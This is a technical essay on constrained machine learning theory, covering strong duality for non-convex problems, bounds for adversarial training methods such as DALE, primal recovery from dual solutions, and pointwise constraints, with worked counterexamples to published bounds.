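Chamon and colleagues extend the idea behind the A and B example to any finite number of average constraints. They prove that the duality gap is zero, even for non-convex losses, under four conditions. There must be finitely many labels, and some function must satisfy every constraint with room to spare. The inputs with a given label must have a non-atomic distribution, which means that no single input has positive probability. The function class must also be decomposable, which means that for any two functions in the class and any set $Z$ of inputs, it contains the splice that equals one function on $Z$ and the other everywhere else. The functions with a finite average square form a decomposable class, but the continuous functions do not, because a splice usually jumps at the border of $Z$.

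The proof uses the region of loss combinations that some function in the class can achieve or beat. With a single input, this region consists of the points at or above $(0,1)$ or $(1,0)$, and it has a notch between the two corners. Splitting the inputs fills the notch and makes the region convex. A flat surface then passes through the optimal point with the whole region on one side of it, and the slopes of this surface are the multipliers. They are finite because the function that satisfies the constraints strictly rules out a vertical surface. The Lagrangian at those multipliers is therefore at least $P^\star$ for every function, so $D^\star \ge P^\star$. Weak duality gives the opposite inequality.

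It remains to show that the region is convex. Given two functions, $\phi$ and $\phi'$, we need a third whose losses are, say, 30% of those of $\phi$ plus 70% of those of $\phi'$. The third function can use $\phi$ on a set $Z$ of inputs and $\phi'$ on the rest, but $Z$ has to account for exactly 30% of the total of each loss, both for $\phi$ and for $\phi'$. An arbitrary 30% of the inputs may not meet this condition, because the losses of $\phi$ might be unusually high there.

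Lyapunov's convexity theorem guarantees that such a set exists. The theorem applies to finitely many quantities spread over the inputs, none of which has a nonzero amount at any single point. If we measure all of these quantities on every possible set, the resulting lists of numbers form a convex region. The empty set gives a list of zeros and the full set gives the totals, so some set gives exactly 30% of every total. Using $\phi$ on that set and $\phi'$ elsewhere produces the required function. *Strong Duality in Risk-Constrained Nonconvex Functional Programming* (2022) describes the non-atomic distribution as something that "patches the holes".

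This use of Lyapunov's theorem is correct but involves more quantities than necessary. Chamon and colleagues keep a separate total for each label, which is why they need finitely many labels. With ten classes, one objective and one constraint, they have 40 quantities. Summing over the labels first leaves four, however many labels there are. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* uses this shorter list.

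For continuous labels, Chamon and colleagues instead divide the range of labels into ever finer slices, but the last step of their argument is not justified. They find functions whose losses come arbitrarily close to the required ones, then conclude that some function attains those losses because the class is closed. A closed class guarantees this only if the functions converge, and they may not. Adding up the labels avoids the problem. *Strong Duality Relations in Nonconvex Risk-Constrained Learning* (Kalogerias, 2023) also treats classification and regression together. Its proof uses an extension of Lyapunov's theorem to infinitely many dimensions, which also allows constraints on risk measures other than the average.

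### From all functions to networks and samples

Networks of a fixed architecture do not form a decomposable class, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Chamon and colleagues begin with a larger class, the closed convex hull of the networks. It contains every weighted average of the networks' outputs and every limit of such averages. If the losses are convex, or if the hull is decomposable and the other conditions hold, the problem over the hull has no duality gap.

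Returning to networks introduces an approximation error $\alpha$. For every function in the hull, some network must have an output that differs from it by at most $\alpha$ on average. If the losses change at most $M$ times as fast as the output, each average loss then changes by at most $M\alpha$. To make room for this, the proof tightens every limit by $M\alpha$ and solves the tightened problem over the hull. The network closest to that solution satisfies the original limits, and its objective is at most $M\alpha$ higher. Undoing the tightening lowers the dual value by at most $M\alpha$ times the sum $\tilde\nu$ of the multipliers, so

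$$P^\star - (1+\tilde\nu)M\alpha \;\le\; D^\star \;\le\; P^\star.$$

Replacing expectations with sample averages then changes the dual value by at most $1+\bar\nu$ times the sampling error $\zeta$. The complete bound is

$$\big|P^\star - \hat D^\star\big| \;\le\; (1+\bar\nu)(M\alpha + \zeta),$$

where $\bar\nu$ is the largest sum of multipliers in the three dual problems: over the hull with tightened limits, over the networks, and on the sample. With one constraint and $p = 0.01$, the bound holds with probability at least 95%. The order of the steps matters. Sampling before returning to networks would require uniform convergence over the whole hull, which generally has infinite VC dimension.

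The multipliers cannot grow without limit if some network satisfies every constraint with a margin. At that network, the Lagrangian is at most its objective loss minus the sum of the multipliers times the margin. The dual value is also at least the lowest objective loss without constraints, which is what $\nu = 0$ gives. The sum of the multipliers times the margin is therefore at most the difference between two objective losses, and so at most $B$:

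$$\bar\nu \le \frac{B}{\text{margin}}.$$

For $B = 1$, $M\alpha = 0.01$ and $\zeta = 0.02$, the bound depends on the margin as follows:

| Margin | Largest possible $\bar\nu$ | Bound on the error in $P^\star$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.33 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 1.53 |

An error of 0.33 is large for a loss between 0 and 1, even though the values used here for $M\alpha$ and $\zeta$ are optimistic. With a margin of 0.1, $M\alpha + \zeta$ would have to be at most 0.0045 to reduce the bound to 0.05. Even if $\alpha$ were zero and the class were so simple that only the chance term in the Rademacher form of $\zeta$ remained, this would take about 111,000 images, more than twice the CIFAR-10 training set.

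The actual multipliers may be much smaller than the cap. In the example with predictions A and B, the cap is 2 and the multiplier is 1. A weight of 0.1 on the clean loss worked well for DALE, and with $\bar\nu = 0.1$ the bound in the table would be 0.033 for any margin. But only the multiplier on the sample is observable, because the other two depend on the true distribution.

### Can one class meet all the assumptions?

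The class of networks must be rich for $\alpha$ to be small but simple for $\zeta$ to be small. Chamon and colleagues describe this as a trade-off that also involves the strictness of the constraints. Rahimi and colleagues observe that strong duality and generalization "typically pull in opposite directions". For non-convex losses and a decomposable hull, however, $\alpha$ cannot be small at all if the VC dimension is finite.

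The earlier example of predictions A and B on inputs between 0 and 1 shows this. Each input can be written in binary. For each digit position, there is a function that predicts A where that digit is 1 and B elsewhere. A decomposable hull that contains "always A" and "always B" contains all of these functions. Any two of them disagree on half of the inputs, so their losses differ by 1/2 on average.

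If $M\alpha$ were below 1/4, the losses of the networks that approximate these functions would also differ from one another by at least $1/2 - 2M\alpha$ on average. There would then be infinitely many networks at least a fixed distance apart, which is impossible in a class of finite VC dimension. So $M\alpha$ is at least 1/4. Since the multiplier in this example is 1, the bound on the error in $P^\star$ is at least 0.5 with any amount of data, which is as large as the single-input gap that the theorem was meant to remove.

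Another problem arises if the weights lie in a closed and bounded set, as Chamon and colleagues assume in one step of their proof. The outputs of ordinary continuous networks then cannot change arbitrarily fast on a bounded set of inputs, and neither can averages of them or limits of those averages. The hull therefore contains no splice with a jump, so it is not decomposable. The version of the theorem for non-convex losses applies to such networks only in trivial cases.

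Boero and colleagues appeal to universal approximation theorems, which guarantee that sufficiently wide networks can closely approximate any function in a broad class. But the required width depends on the function, and wider networks have a larger $\zeta$. The network could grow with the sample, but the number of samples needed would then depend on how complicated the functions required for the given distribution are.

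The gap can be small even when the theorem does not apply. The example with A and B needs only one splice, at 0.5. The class of functions that predict A below some cutoff and B above it has VC dimension 1 and is far from decomposable. Yet as the cutoff moves from 0 to 1, the two losses move along the straight line from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, so there is no notch and no gap. Being able to make every splice ensures a convex region for all losses and all non-atomic distributions, but a single problem needs far fewer splices. I think this is the best reason to expect small gaps for neural networks, which can divide their inputs in many ways. However, this argument does not give a bound, and there is no practical way to compute $\alpha$ for a ResNet-18.

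### Adversarial training and convex losses

Splicing is less useful for the robust loss. The clean loss at an input depends only on the prediction there, but the robust loss depends on the predictions at all the points that the adversary can reach. Suppose the model again predicts A below 0.5 and B above it, and the adversary can move an input by 0.03. The adversary can then push inputs just below 0.5 across the border, which raises their objective loss from 0 to 1. The average robust loss is 0.53 and the dual value is still 0.5, so a gap of 0.03 remains. This example has only one border, but the set that Lyapunov's theorem provides may be so finely divided that the adversary can push almost any input across a border.

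The robust version of the bound, Proposition 4.4 of Robey and colleagues, assumes a convex loss and needs no splicing. Cross-entropy satisfies this assumption because it is convex in the predicted probabilities. At each perturbed input, the loss of two networks' averaged output is therefore at most the average of their two losses, and the same then holds for the robust loss. This part of the argument also applies to the Kullback–Leibler divergence that DALE uses on CIFAR-10, which is jointly convex in its two predictions.

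The problem as a whole is still not convex, because the average of two networks' outputs need not be the output of any network with the same architecture. The error $\alpha$ measures how closely a single network can approximate such an average. With convex losses, a small $\alpha$ no longer rules out a finite VC dimension. For example, $\alpha$ is zero for linear functions, since the average of two linear functions is linear.

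Proposition 4.4 requires the approximation to be within $\alpha$ at every input, not just on average, since an adversary could otherwise steer inputs to wherever it is worst. With $\zeta_R$ and $\zeta_C$ for the sampling errors of the robust and clean losses, the published bound is

$$\big|P^\star - \hat D^\star\big| \;\le\; M\alpha + (1+\bar\nu)\max(\zeta_R, \zeta_C).$$

Here $M\alpha$ should be multiplied by $1+\bar\nu$ but is not. The proof tightens the limit on the clean loss by $M\alpha$ but leaves out the resulting increase in the dual value.

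A class of two networks shows that the published bound can fail. Let the loss be the probability that a network gives to the wrong class, so that $M = 1$, and let $\rho = 0.4$:

| Network | Clean loss | Robust loss | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brittle: 0 on clean inputs, up to 1 under attack | 0 | 1 | $1 - 0.4\nu$ |
| Flat: 0.5 everywhere | 0.5 | 0.5 | $0.5 + 0.1\nu$ |

Only the brittle network satisfies the limit, so $P^\star = 1$. The dual value is 0.6, attained at $\nu = 1$, so the gap is 0.4. Every weighted average of the two networks is within 0.25 of one of them at all inputs, so $\alpha = 0.25$. With unlimited data, the published bound is therefore 0.25, which is less than the actual gap. Restoring the missing term gives a valid bound of $(1+1)\times 0.25 = 0.5$. Chamon and colleagues include that term, as does *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*. For the earlier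 figures with a margin of 0.1, including the term raises the bound from 0.23 to 0.33.

The proof also applies its assumption about $\alpha$ too broadly. The assumption covers averages of two networks, but the solution over the hull may be an average of many. An average of four networks is an average of two such averages, so the error could reach $2\alpha$, and it could grow further with more networks. Assuming an error of at most $\alpha$ over the whole hull would fix this.

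For cross-entropy, $M$ is also a practical obstacle, because the loss is very steep at low probabilities. If no predicted probability can fall below 0.0001, $M$ is 10,000, and $M\alpha = 0.01$ requires a network that matches the averaged output to within $\alpha = 10^{-6}$ at every input.

Robey and colleagues also show that if some classifier has zero clean loss, the multiplier is at most that classifier's robust loss divided by $\rho$. For the brittle network, this bound is $1/0.4 = 2.5$, while the actual multiplier is 1. Halving $\rho$ doubles the bound, so the guarantee can weaken as the limit on the clean loss gets stricter.

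### Robust overfitting

Proposition 4.4 needs uniform convergence for the robust loss too. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that classical results do not provide it, but cite a "growing body of evidence" that it holds for deep networks.

For a linear image classifier whose weight vector has length at most $W$, an adversary who can change each of $d$ pixels by $\varepsilon$ can shift the output by at most $\varepsilon W\sqrt d$. This adds at most about $0.4\,\varepsilon W\sqrt{d/N}$ to the Rademacher complexity. For CIFAR-10, with $d = 3{,}072$ and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the addition is $0.7\,W/\sqrt N$. The bound for the clean loss is $55\,W/\sqrt N$, because an image with pixels between 0 and 1 can have a length of up to $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$. The adversary therefore adds only about 1% to the bound.

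The addition would matter much more if the length of the inputs stayed fixed while the number of pixels grew. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that bounds on robust generalization must depend on the dimension unless the problem has additional structure, and that robust learning can need far more labelled data even in simple models.

Deep networks show a clear difference between training and test robustness. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) follows adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with perturbation limits from 2/255 to 8/255. Robustness on test images peaks and then declines, while robust error on training images keeps falling. This pattern, called robust overfitting, is milder at 2/255 than at the larger limits.

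*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) measures the difference as robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on the test set. When the loss counts errors, $\zeta_R$ is at least this large, apart from noise in the test set and any weakness of the attack. For example, if a network classified 90% of attacked training images correctly but only 50% of attacked test images, $\zeta_R$ would be at least about 0.4. The bound would then also be at least about 0.4, even with a multiplier of zero.

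Keeping the best checkpoint, as Robey did, is sensible in practice but does not improve the bound, because uniform convergence has to hold even for the overfitted networks that longer training would reach. $\zeta_R$ can therefore be large even if the selected network generalizes well.

Robust overfitting suggests that $\zeta_R$ is large at 50,000 images, but it does not disprove the assumption, which only requires $\zeta_R$ to shrink as the sample grows. Robey and colleagues conclude that the constrained problem yields robust models with high clean accuracy "at little cost to the sample complexity". This conclusion is reasonable if the comparison is with robust learning without the constraint, but robust learning may itself need much more data than ordinary learning.

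An analysis of the training algorithm may fit the evidence better than a bound for the whole class. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) analyzes algorithmic stability, or how much the trained model changes when one training example changes. For convex losses and training spread over a network of computers, it derives a bound on the generalization error that grows with the size of the perturbations and the number of training steps. The generalization error of deep networks also grows with both. However, the theory doesn't cover networks such as ResNet-18, whose losses are not convex, and the experiments use only logistic regression. Using such a bound in Proposition 4.4 would also require accounting for a multiplier that depends on the training data.

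## From the dual solution to a trained network

A small duality gap means that the optimal value of the dual problem is close to the best robust loss. It doesn't by itself produce a network that achieves this loss while keeping its clean loss within the limit. Finding such a network from a dual solution is the problem of primal recovery.

### A tie at the optimal weight

Suppose there are only two networks and the limit on the clean loss is $\rho = 0.8$:

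| Network | Robust loss | Clean loss | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 1.5 | 0.7 | $1.5 - 0.1\nu$ |
| Violating | 1.4 | 0.9 | $1.4 + 0.1\nu$ |

Only the compliant network meets the limit, so $P^\star = 1.5$. The smaller of the two Lagrangians is largest at $\nu = 0.5$, where both equal 1.45. The dual value is only 0.05 below $P^\star$, but exactly minimizing the Lagrangian at that weight can return either network.

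A slightly higher weight would break the tie in favour of the compliant network, but this can miss a better one. A third network with a robust loss of 1.46 and a clean loss of exactly 0.8 would be the best choice. However, its Lagrangian would be 1.46 at every weight, and one of the other two networks always has a Lagrangian of 1.45 or less, so no weight would select it.

The theorem of Chamon and colleagues that bounds the duality gap also shows that, at the optimal empirical weights, at least one network that minimizes the Lagrangian exceeds each limit by no more than the sampling error $\zeta$. With a single constraint, as in DALE, this follows because at least one minimizer must meet the limit on the sample. If every minimizer violated it, a higher weight would raise the dual value, so the weight could not have been optimal.

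But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training finds this minimizer. It also relates $P^\star$ to the dual value, not to the minimizer's own loss. When the third network is included, the compliant network is the only minimizer that meets the limit, and its robust loss is 0.04 higher than necessary.

With several constraints, even the existence claim can fail. Suppose two networks have the same objective loss. The first exceeds one limit by 0.1 and stays 0.1 below another, and the second does the reverse. A third network stays 1 below both limits, but its objective loss is higher by 1. Weights of 0.2 on each constraint are optimal, because unequal weights lower the dual value and larger equal weights don't raise it. At those weights, the third network's Lagrangian is 0.6 higher than that of the first two, so the first two are the minimizers, and each violates a limit. One can choose outputs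 and linear losses for these networks that satisfy all the theorem's assumptions.

### What dual ascent estimates

Chamon and colleagues analyse dual ascent on the assumption that every step finds a near-exact minimizer, meaning a network whose empirical Lagrangian is within some $\tau$ of the lowest possible. According to their Theorem 2, the Lagrangian of the last network at the last weight satisfies, with high probability,

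$$\big|P^\star - \hat L\big| \;\le\; \tau + (2+\bar\nu)(M\alpha + \zeta).$$

The dual step size $\eta_d$ can be at most $2\zeta/(mB^2)$ for $m$ constraints. For one constraint with optimal weight $\nu^\star$, the number of steps is $\nu^{\star 2}/(2\eta_d M\alpha)$, rounded up, plus one. With $M\alpha = 0.01$, $\zeta = 0.02$, $B = 1$ and an optimal weight of 0.5, the largest permitted step size is 0.04 and the theorem requires 314 steps. Each step is a complete training run. DALE took 23 hours to train for 200 epochs, so 314 such runs from scratch would take about ten months, though starting each run from the previous network should shorten this a lot.

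The result would estimate $P^\star$ with an error of at most $0.075 + \tau$ if no multiplier in the bound exceeds 0.5, but it would not provide a guarantee for the last network. In the example with two networks, the Lagrangian near $\nu = 0.5$ is about 1.45 whichever network the last step returns. Chamon and colleagues state that the last network need not be near-optimal or even approximately feasible.

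### Drawing a network at random

Their Theorem 3 does cover feasibility, but for a network drawn at random from all those that dual ascent produced along the way. The argument for the constraint is short. Each update raises the weight by at least $\eta_d$ times the violation, since the cut-off at zero can only push the weight up. Starting from zero and adding up $T$ updates gives

$$\text{average clean loss} \;\le\; \rho + \frac{\nu_T}{\eta_d T},$$

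where $\nu_T$ is the final weight. If some network satisfies the constraint with a margin, the weight stays bounded and the last term disappears as $T$ grows. On new data, the sampling error $\zeta$ comes on top.

For the objective, one can expand the square of the weight after each update and add up the results. The average of the weight times the violation then comes out no lower than $-\eta_d B^2/2$. A near-exact minimizer has a Lagrangian of at most $\hat D^\star + \tau$ at every step, so

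$$\text{average robust loss} \;\le\; \hat D^\star + \tau + \frac{\eta_d B^2}{2}.$$

With $\eta_d = 0.1$ in the two-network example, the weight rises from 0 to 0.5 in 50 steps, and then the two networks alternate. After 1,000 steps, the average clean loss is 0.805 and the average robust loss is about 1.45, which is below $P^\star = 1.5$ because mixing networks closes the duality gap. But just over half of the networks exceed the limit by 0.1, so a network drawn at random for deployment has about an even chance of violating it.

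The guarantee is more useful if the system draws a new network for every prediction. An attacker who doesn't know which network will be drawn needs one perturbation that works against all of them, and the average loss it causes is at most the mean of their robust losses. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, object that storing a growing collection of networks is impractical and that random predictions are harder to explain. For convex losses such as cross-entropy, averaging the networks' predicted probabilities removes the randomness and keeps both bounds, but it requires running every network on every image.

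### What DALE changes

Neither theorem covers DALE, because it does not fully minimize the Lagrangian between updates of the weight and its gradients come from approximate perturbations. The published algorithm makes one pass through the training images between updates, and it would take only a single gradient step if the experiments updated the weight after every batch. Chamon and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees no longer hold when training alternates between updating the network and the weight in this way, although they do the same in their experiments and report good results.

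Half of Theorem 3 still holds, however. The inequality for the average clean loss depends only on the rule for updating the weight, so it holds however badly the network is trained. If DALE updates its weight after every batch, 200 epochs contain about 77,000 updates. With $\eta_d = 0.001$ and a final weight of, say, 0.2, the clean loss averaged over the updates exceeds the limit by at most 0.0026. With one update per epoch, as in the published algorithm, the same calculation gives a bound of 1.0, which is too large to be useful. The inequality for the robust loss does not hold as generally, because it requires a near-exact minimizer at every step.

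Robey and colleagues kept the checkpoint that performed best on held-out images rather than drawing one at random. If "best" meant most robust, as it did when they chose the hyperparameters, this choice favours checkpoints whose clean loss is above the limit. A run that satisfies the constraint on average can still yield a checkpoint that violates it.

### When every minimizer is nearly feasible

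Elenter and colleagues ask when randomization is unnecessary. They compare the networks with a larger convex class of functions, such as the closed convex hull of the networks. Convexity alone does not prevent ties among the minimizers of the Lagrangian. For example, the problem of minimizing $-x$ for $x$ between $-1$ and 1, subject to $x \le 0$, has an optimal multiplier of 1. The Lagrangian is then $-x + x = 0$ everywhere, so the infeasible point $x = 1$ minimizes it just as well as the solution $x = 0$.

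They therefore assume that the objective is strongly convex in the function's outputs with constant $c$, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as a parabola. Then, for each weight, the Lagrangian has a single minimizer in the larger class, and at the optimal weight this minimizer solves the constrained problem. At the weight that is optimal for the networks, the best network's Lagrangian is within $M\alpha(1+\nu)$ of the minimum over the larger class. By strong convexity, the network's outputs are then within $\sqrt{2M\alpha(1+\nu)/c}$ of the minimizer's outputs at that weight, and the constraint loss changes at most $M$ times as fast as the outputs.

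The optimal weights for the two classes also differ slightly, which adds a second error. For one constraint, the result is Theorem 3.1:

$$\big|\text{constraint loss of the network} - \text{constraint loss of the solution}\big| \;\le\; MK\sqrt{\frac{2M\alpha(1+\nu)}{c}}.$$

The bound applies to every minimizer at the optimal weight. The factor $K$ is at least 2 and grows when the problem is badly conditioned or the limit is hard to meet. The theorem also requires smooth losses, linearly independent constraint gradients at the solution, and a function that satisfies the constraints by a wider margin than usual.

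The square root makes the guarantee much weaker than the bound on the duality gap. For $M = c = 1$ and weights of 0.5, the smallest possible $K$ is 2.5, which gives:

| Approximation error $\alpha$ | Bound on the duality gap | Bound on the error in the constraint loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.43 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00015 | 0.043 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000015 | 0.0043 |

The network's objective loss is within a similar distance of $P^\star$, because the bound on that distance includes the weight times the error in the constraint loss.

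For actual dual ascent, Elenter and colleagues bound the violation at the iterate with the highest dual value so far. In this bound, the minimization error $\tau$ and a term proportional to the step size are added to the approximation error under the square root. With a step size of 0.04, $\tau = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the quantity under the root triples and the bound grows by a factor of about 1.7. These results assume unlimited data.

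The experiment trained a small two-layer network to predict reoffending on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. The constraints required its predictions to stay nearly the same when the recorded gender or race changed. After the training accuracy had settled, at least one constraint was violated in 85% of the iterations, and each constraint but one was violated in 30–45% of them. Yet the last network had about the same accuracy and constraint satisfaction as networks drawn at random from the run, which suggests that most violations were small.

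As the theorem predicts, the largest violation also fell as the model became richer, by up to a factor of ten. But Elenter and colleagues varied the richness by projecting the inputs onto fewer dimensions, which also removes information from the data. The comparison therefore changes the learning problem as well as the network.

Boero, Nixon and Ribeiro (2026), in *Learning Samples Importance*, prove a similar theorem for constraints at individual data points. Their bound includes the sampling error, which also appears under a square root. If $\zeta$ shrinks as the inverse square root of the sample size, halving that part of the bound takes 16 times as much data.

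### Breaking the tie with a quadratic penalty

*AL-CoLe* changes the Lagrangian instead. At $\nu = 0$, the augmented Lagrangian is the objective plus $\tfrac{\beta}{2}$ times the squared violation, so staying below the limit does not lower its value. In the two-network example, the compliant network has the value 1.5 and the violating one $1.4 + 0.005\beta$. For any $\beta$ above 20, only the compliant network minimizes the augmented Lagrangian, and the dual value is exactly $P^\star$. If the third network is available, with its value of 1.46, it is the minimizer for any $\beta$ above 12, although no weight in the ordinary Lagrangian could make it one.

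The strong duality theorem behind this needs neither convex losses nor a rich class of networks. It assumes that the objective is bounded below, that the losses are bounded and depend continuously on the parameters, and that the set of parameters is closed. The networks that nearly satisfy the limits and have a low enough objective must also form a compact set. Under the further smoothness conditions that make constrained ERM work, the solution on the sample has an expected loss within

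$$(2+\bar\nu)\,\zeta + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,m\,\zeta^2$$

of $P^\star$ and exceeds each limit by at most $\zeta$. For $\zeta = 0.02$, $\bar\nu = 0.5$, $\beta = 30$ and one constraint, the first error is 0.056. The approximation error $\alpha$ no longer appears.

A separate theorem covers the networks produced during training. It assumes that the weights and penalties approach the dual optimum, with slightly more penalty than needed, and that each network minimizes the augmented Lagrangian up to an error that shrinks to zero. The networks then satisfy the sample constraints in the limit, and if the weights stay bounded, the networks' loss approaches the best possible. The extra penalty matters because at $\beta = 20$ the first two networks would still tie.

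The theorem gives no rate, and it requires the minimization error to vanish, which is a stronger condition than the fixed $\tau$ of Chamon and colleagues. A large $\beta$ also makes the function steeper and harder to minimize, so the difficulty becomes finding a minimizer rather than choosing among them.

The experiment again uses COMPAS. Flipping the recorded gender changed 1.5% of predictions, down from 7.6% for what was apparently the last network of the ordinary method. Networks drawn at random from the ordinary run did about as well, so the main benefit was getting a single dependable network.

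### Language models

This theory suits language model alignment better than it suits adversarial training. A common formulation maximizes the model's helpfulness while keeping expected safety violations below a limit. The usual objective also penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, which makes the best distribution over responses unique for each weight on the safety constraint. Ties can then occur only among the networks that approximate that distribution.

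*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes a method from 2025 that alternates between optimizing the language model for the current weight and updating the weight. The method's theory bounds the errors in helpfulness and safety at near-optimal weights, but a gap remains that depends on how well the model's parameters can represent the best distribution. The main experiments used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human judgements about helpful and harmful responses.

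This is the same kind of guarantee that Elenter and colleagues give. It applies to a near-optimal weight and a model optimized for that weight, not to a training run that changes both at once. The 2026 paper describes guarantees for the last iterate of such runs as an open question and addresses it with optimistic updates, a family that includes PI control.

### What carries over to robust classifiers

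Elenter and colleagues list DALE among the methods whose last or best network works well in practice, but their theorem does not cover it because the robust loss is not strongly convex. This loss depends on the prediction at the most damaging perturbation, so small changes to the predictions elsewhere do not affect it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence that DALE uses on CIFAR-10 has an even larger flat region, since it is zero for every classifier that ignores its input. The maximum over perturbations can also have kinks, which conflicts with the smoothness assumed by both Elenter and colleagues and the sample guarantee in *AL-CoLe*.

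For DALE's single constraint, feasibility is less of a concern than optimality. Anyone can measure the trained network's clean loss on fresh images and reject the network if the loss is too high. There is no comparable check of optimality, because weak duality gives a lower bound on the best robust loss only at the global minimum of the Lagrangian, and we cannot tell from gradient descent whether it has found that minimum.

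The conclusion of Elenter and colleagues' theorem could still hold for DALE. A small experiment would test this by fixing the weight $\nu$ at its final value from an adaptive run and training several networks from different random starts. If all of them had clean losses near $\rho$, ties between very different networks would be unlikely to matter in practice. If the clean losses were scattered on both sides of $\rho$, the augmented Lagrangian would be worth trying. It would replace $\nu$ in DALE's gradient step with $\nu$ plus $\beta$ times the violation, or with zero if that sum is negative.

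The experiments of Elenter and colleagues and of *AL-CoLe* concern fairness, not attacks. Among later tests, the closest to adversarial robustness is an MNIST experiment that Boero and colleagues describe as robust classification. They minimize the squared norm of a convolutional network's weights while requiring every training image to be classified correctly by a set margin. In a linear classifier, this would maximize the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest image and so protect against small perturbations. The objective is less closely tied to that distance in a convolutional network, and training involves no adversarial perturbations.

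## Constraints that must hold at every data point

### What an average can hide

One in ten CIFAR-10 images shows a truck. If a network gave the correct class a probability of about 0.0003 on every truck, which is a clean loss of 8, and had almost no loss on anything else, its average loss would be about 0.8. That would meet the limit typically used with DALE.

Several limits at once can hide even more. Suppose two losses may each average at most 0.5. Half of the inputs have losses of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other half have 0.1 and 0.9. Both averages meet their limits, but no single input does. For reasons like these, Boero and colleagues study pointwise constraints, which must hold at almost every data point:

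$$P^\star = \min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_0(f_\theta(x),y)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell(f_\theta(x),y) \le c \;\text{ for almost every } (x,y).$$

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, measured the difference on small language models. The models learned to rank search results, to decide when to call a software tool, and to refuse harmful requests. The table gives the average constraint loss over the worst 5% of test examples:

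| Training | Ranking | Tool calling | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 105 | 16 | 0.32 |
| Limit on the average | 120 | 18 | 0.31 |
| Limit at every example | 2.4 | 9.4 | 0.09 |

In the ranking task, neither a tighter limit on the average nor a heavier penalty removed the largest violations. Hounie and colleagues also report that pointwise limits gave a better average objective than average limits in all three tasks. Their figures show this for only two of them. For tool calling, the objective was 7.5 with pointwise limits and 7 with average limits, a difference within the error bars. If the limits were equal, exact optimization could not produce this advantage, because every model that meets the limit at each example also meets it on average. Unless the limits differed, the gains must therefore come from easier training or better generalization.

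### The 2020 theory

Chamon and Ribeiro included pointwise constraints in their theory from the start. On a sample, they require the limit to hold at each of the $N$ training examples, and every example gets its own multiplier $\nu_n$. After each round of training, the multiplier changes according to that example's violation:

$$\nu_n \leftarrow \Big[\nu_n + \frac{\eta_d}{N}\big(\ell(f_\theta(x_n),y_n) - c\big)\Big]_+.$$

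Examples that stay above the limit get more and more weight, while the multipliers of easy examples fall to zero.

One experiment used the Adult dataset, where a small network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The constraint required the prediction to stay almost the same when the recorded gender changed. It reduced the share of test predictions that flipped with gender from about 8% to about 0.1%. At the end of training, nearly 96% of the multipliers were zero. The people with the largest multipliers were more often married, non-white or born outside the US, which suggests that the requirement was hardest to meet for these groups. A limit on the average did almost as well here, with 0.2% of predictions flipped.

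The 2020 theorem on constrained ERM fails for average constraints but holds when all the constraints are pointwise. A hypothesis that meets a limit at almost every data point also meets it on any sample with probability one, so sampling noise can't exclude the best hypothesis. The usual argument for ERM then shows that the learned hypothesis has an expected loss of at most $P^\star + 2\zeta$. It also violates the constraint on only a small fraction of new data.

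This guarantee bounds the loss only from above, since the learned hypothesis can still have a loss far below $P^\star$ by breaking constraints that the sample doesn't enforce. In an appendix, Chamon and Ribeiro also claim a bound in both directions, but its proof assumes that the sample solution can't have a lower expected loss than the true solution. That would be true only if the sample solution satisfied all the constraints.

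### A problem with one unknown number

Boero and colleagues adopt the two-sided definition that Chamon and colleagues use for average constraints. They show with a small example that uniform convergence is then not enough. Let $x$ be a random number between 0 and 1 that can come arbitrarily close to 0, and consider

$$\min_\theta\; (\theta - 1)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta \le x \;\text{ for almost every } x.$$

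The objective pulls $\theta$ towards 1, but the smallest possible values of $x$ hold it at 0, so $P^\star = 1$. On a sample, only the smallest observed value $x_{\min}$ matters. The solution is $\theta = x_{\min}$, with value $(1-x_{\min})^2$, and the error is

$$1 - (1-x_{\min})^2 = 2x_{\min} - x_{\min}^2.$$

Uniform convergence holds easily here. The objective doesn't depend on $x$ at all, and the sample average of $\theta - x$ differs from its expectation by the same small amount for every $\theta$. But the error depends on how often small values of $x$ occur. If $x$ is uniform, $x_{\min}$ shrinks like $1/N$. If the probability of a value below $x$ is $e^{1-1/x}$, small values are extremely rare, and $x_{\min}$ shrinks only like $1/\log N$. The median errors are:

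| Samples $N$ | Error, uniform $x$ | Error, small $x$ very rare |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.014 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | 0.00014 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000014 | 0.13 |

In the second case, an error of 0.01 would take about $10^{86}$ samples. This case also contradicts the two-sided bound in the 2020 appendix, which shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt N$.

No other learning rule can avoid the problem. Suppose $x$ is either always 1/2, or is 1/2 except one time in a billion, when it is 0. The optimal value is 1/4 in the first case and 1 in the second, but a million samples will almost always all be 1/2 in either case.

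With a million samples, the learned $\theta$ exceeds a new $x$ only about once in a million draws, whatever the distribution of $x$. In the rare case, however, $\theta$ is about 0.066, so a violation can be that large. The one-sided definition accepts this solution, which is good if the application can tolerate a one-in-a-million failure. It isn't good if the constraint must hold everywhere, and the distance from $P^\star$ is a sign of this.

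### Bounded multipliers

The difficulty appears in the multipliers. If the constraints have total weight $m$, the Lagrangian reaches its minimum at $\theta = 1 - m/2$, where it equals $m - m^2/4$ minus the weighted sum of the $x$ values. This minimum is largest when $m = 2$ and all the weight is at $x = 0$, which gives the correct value of 1.

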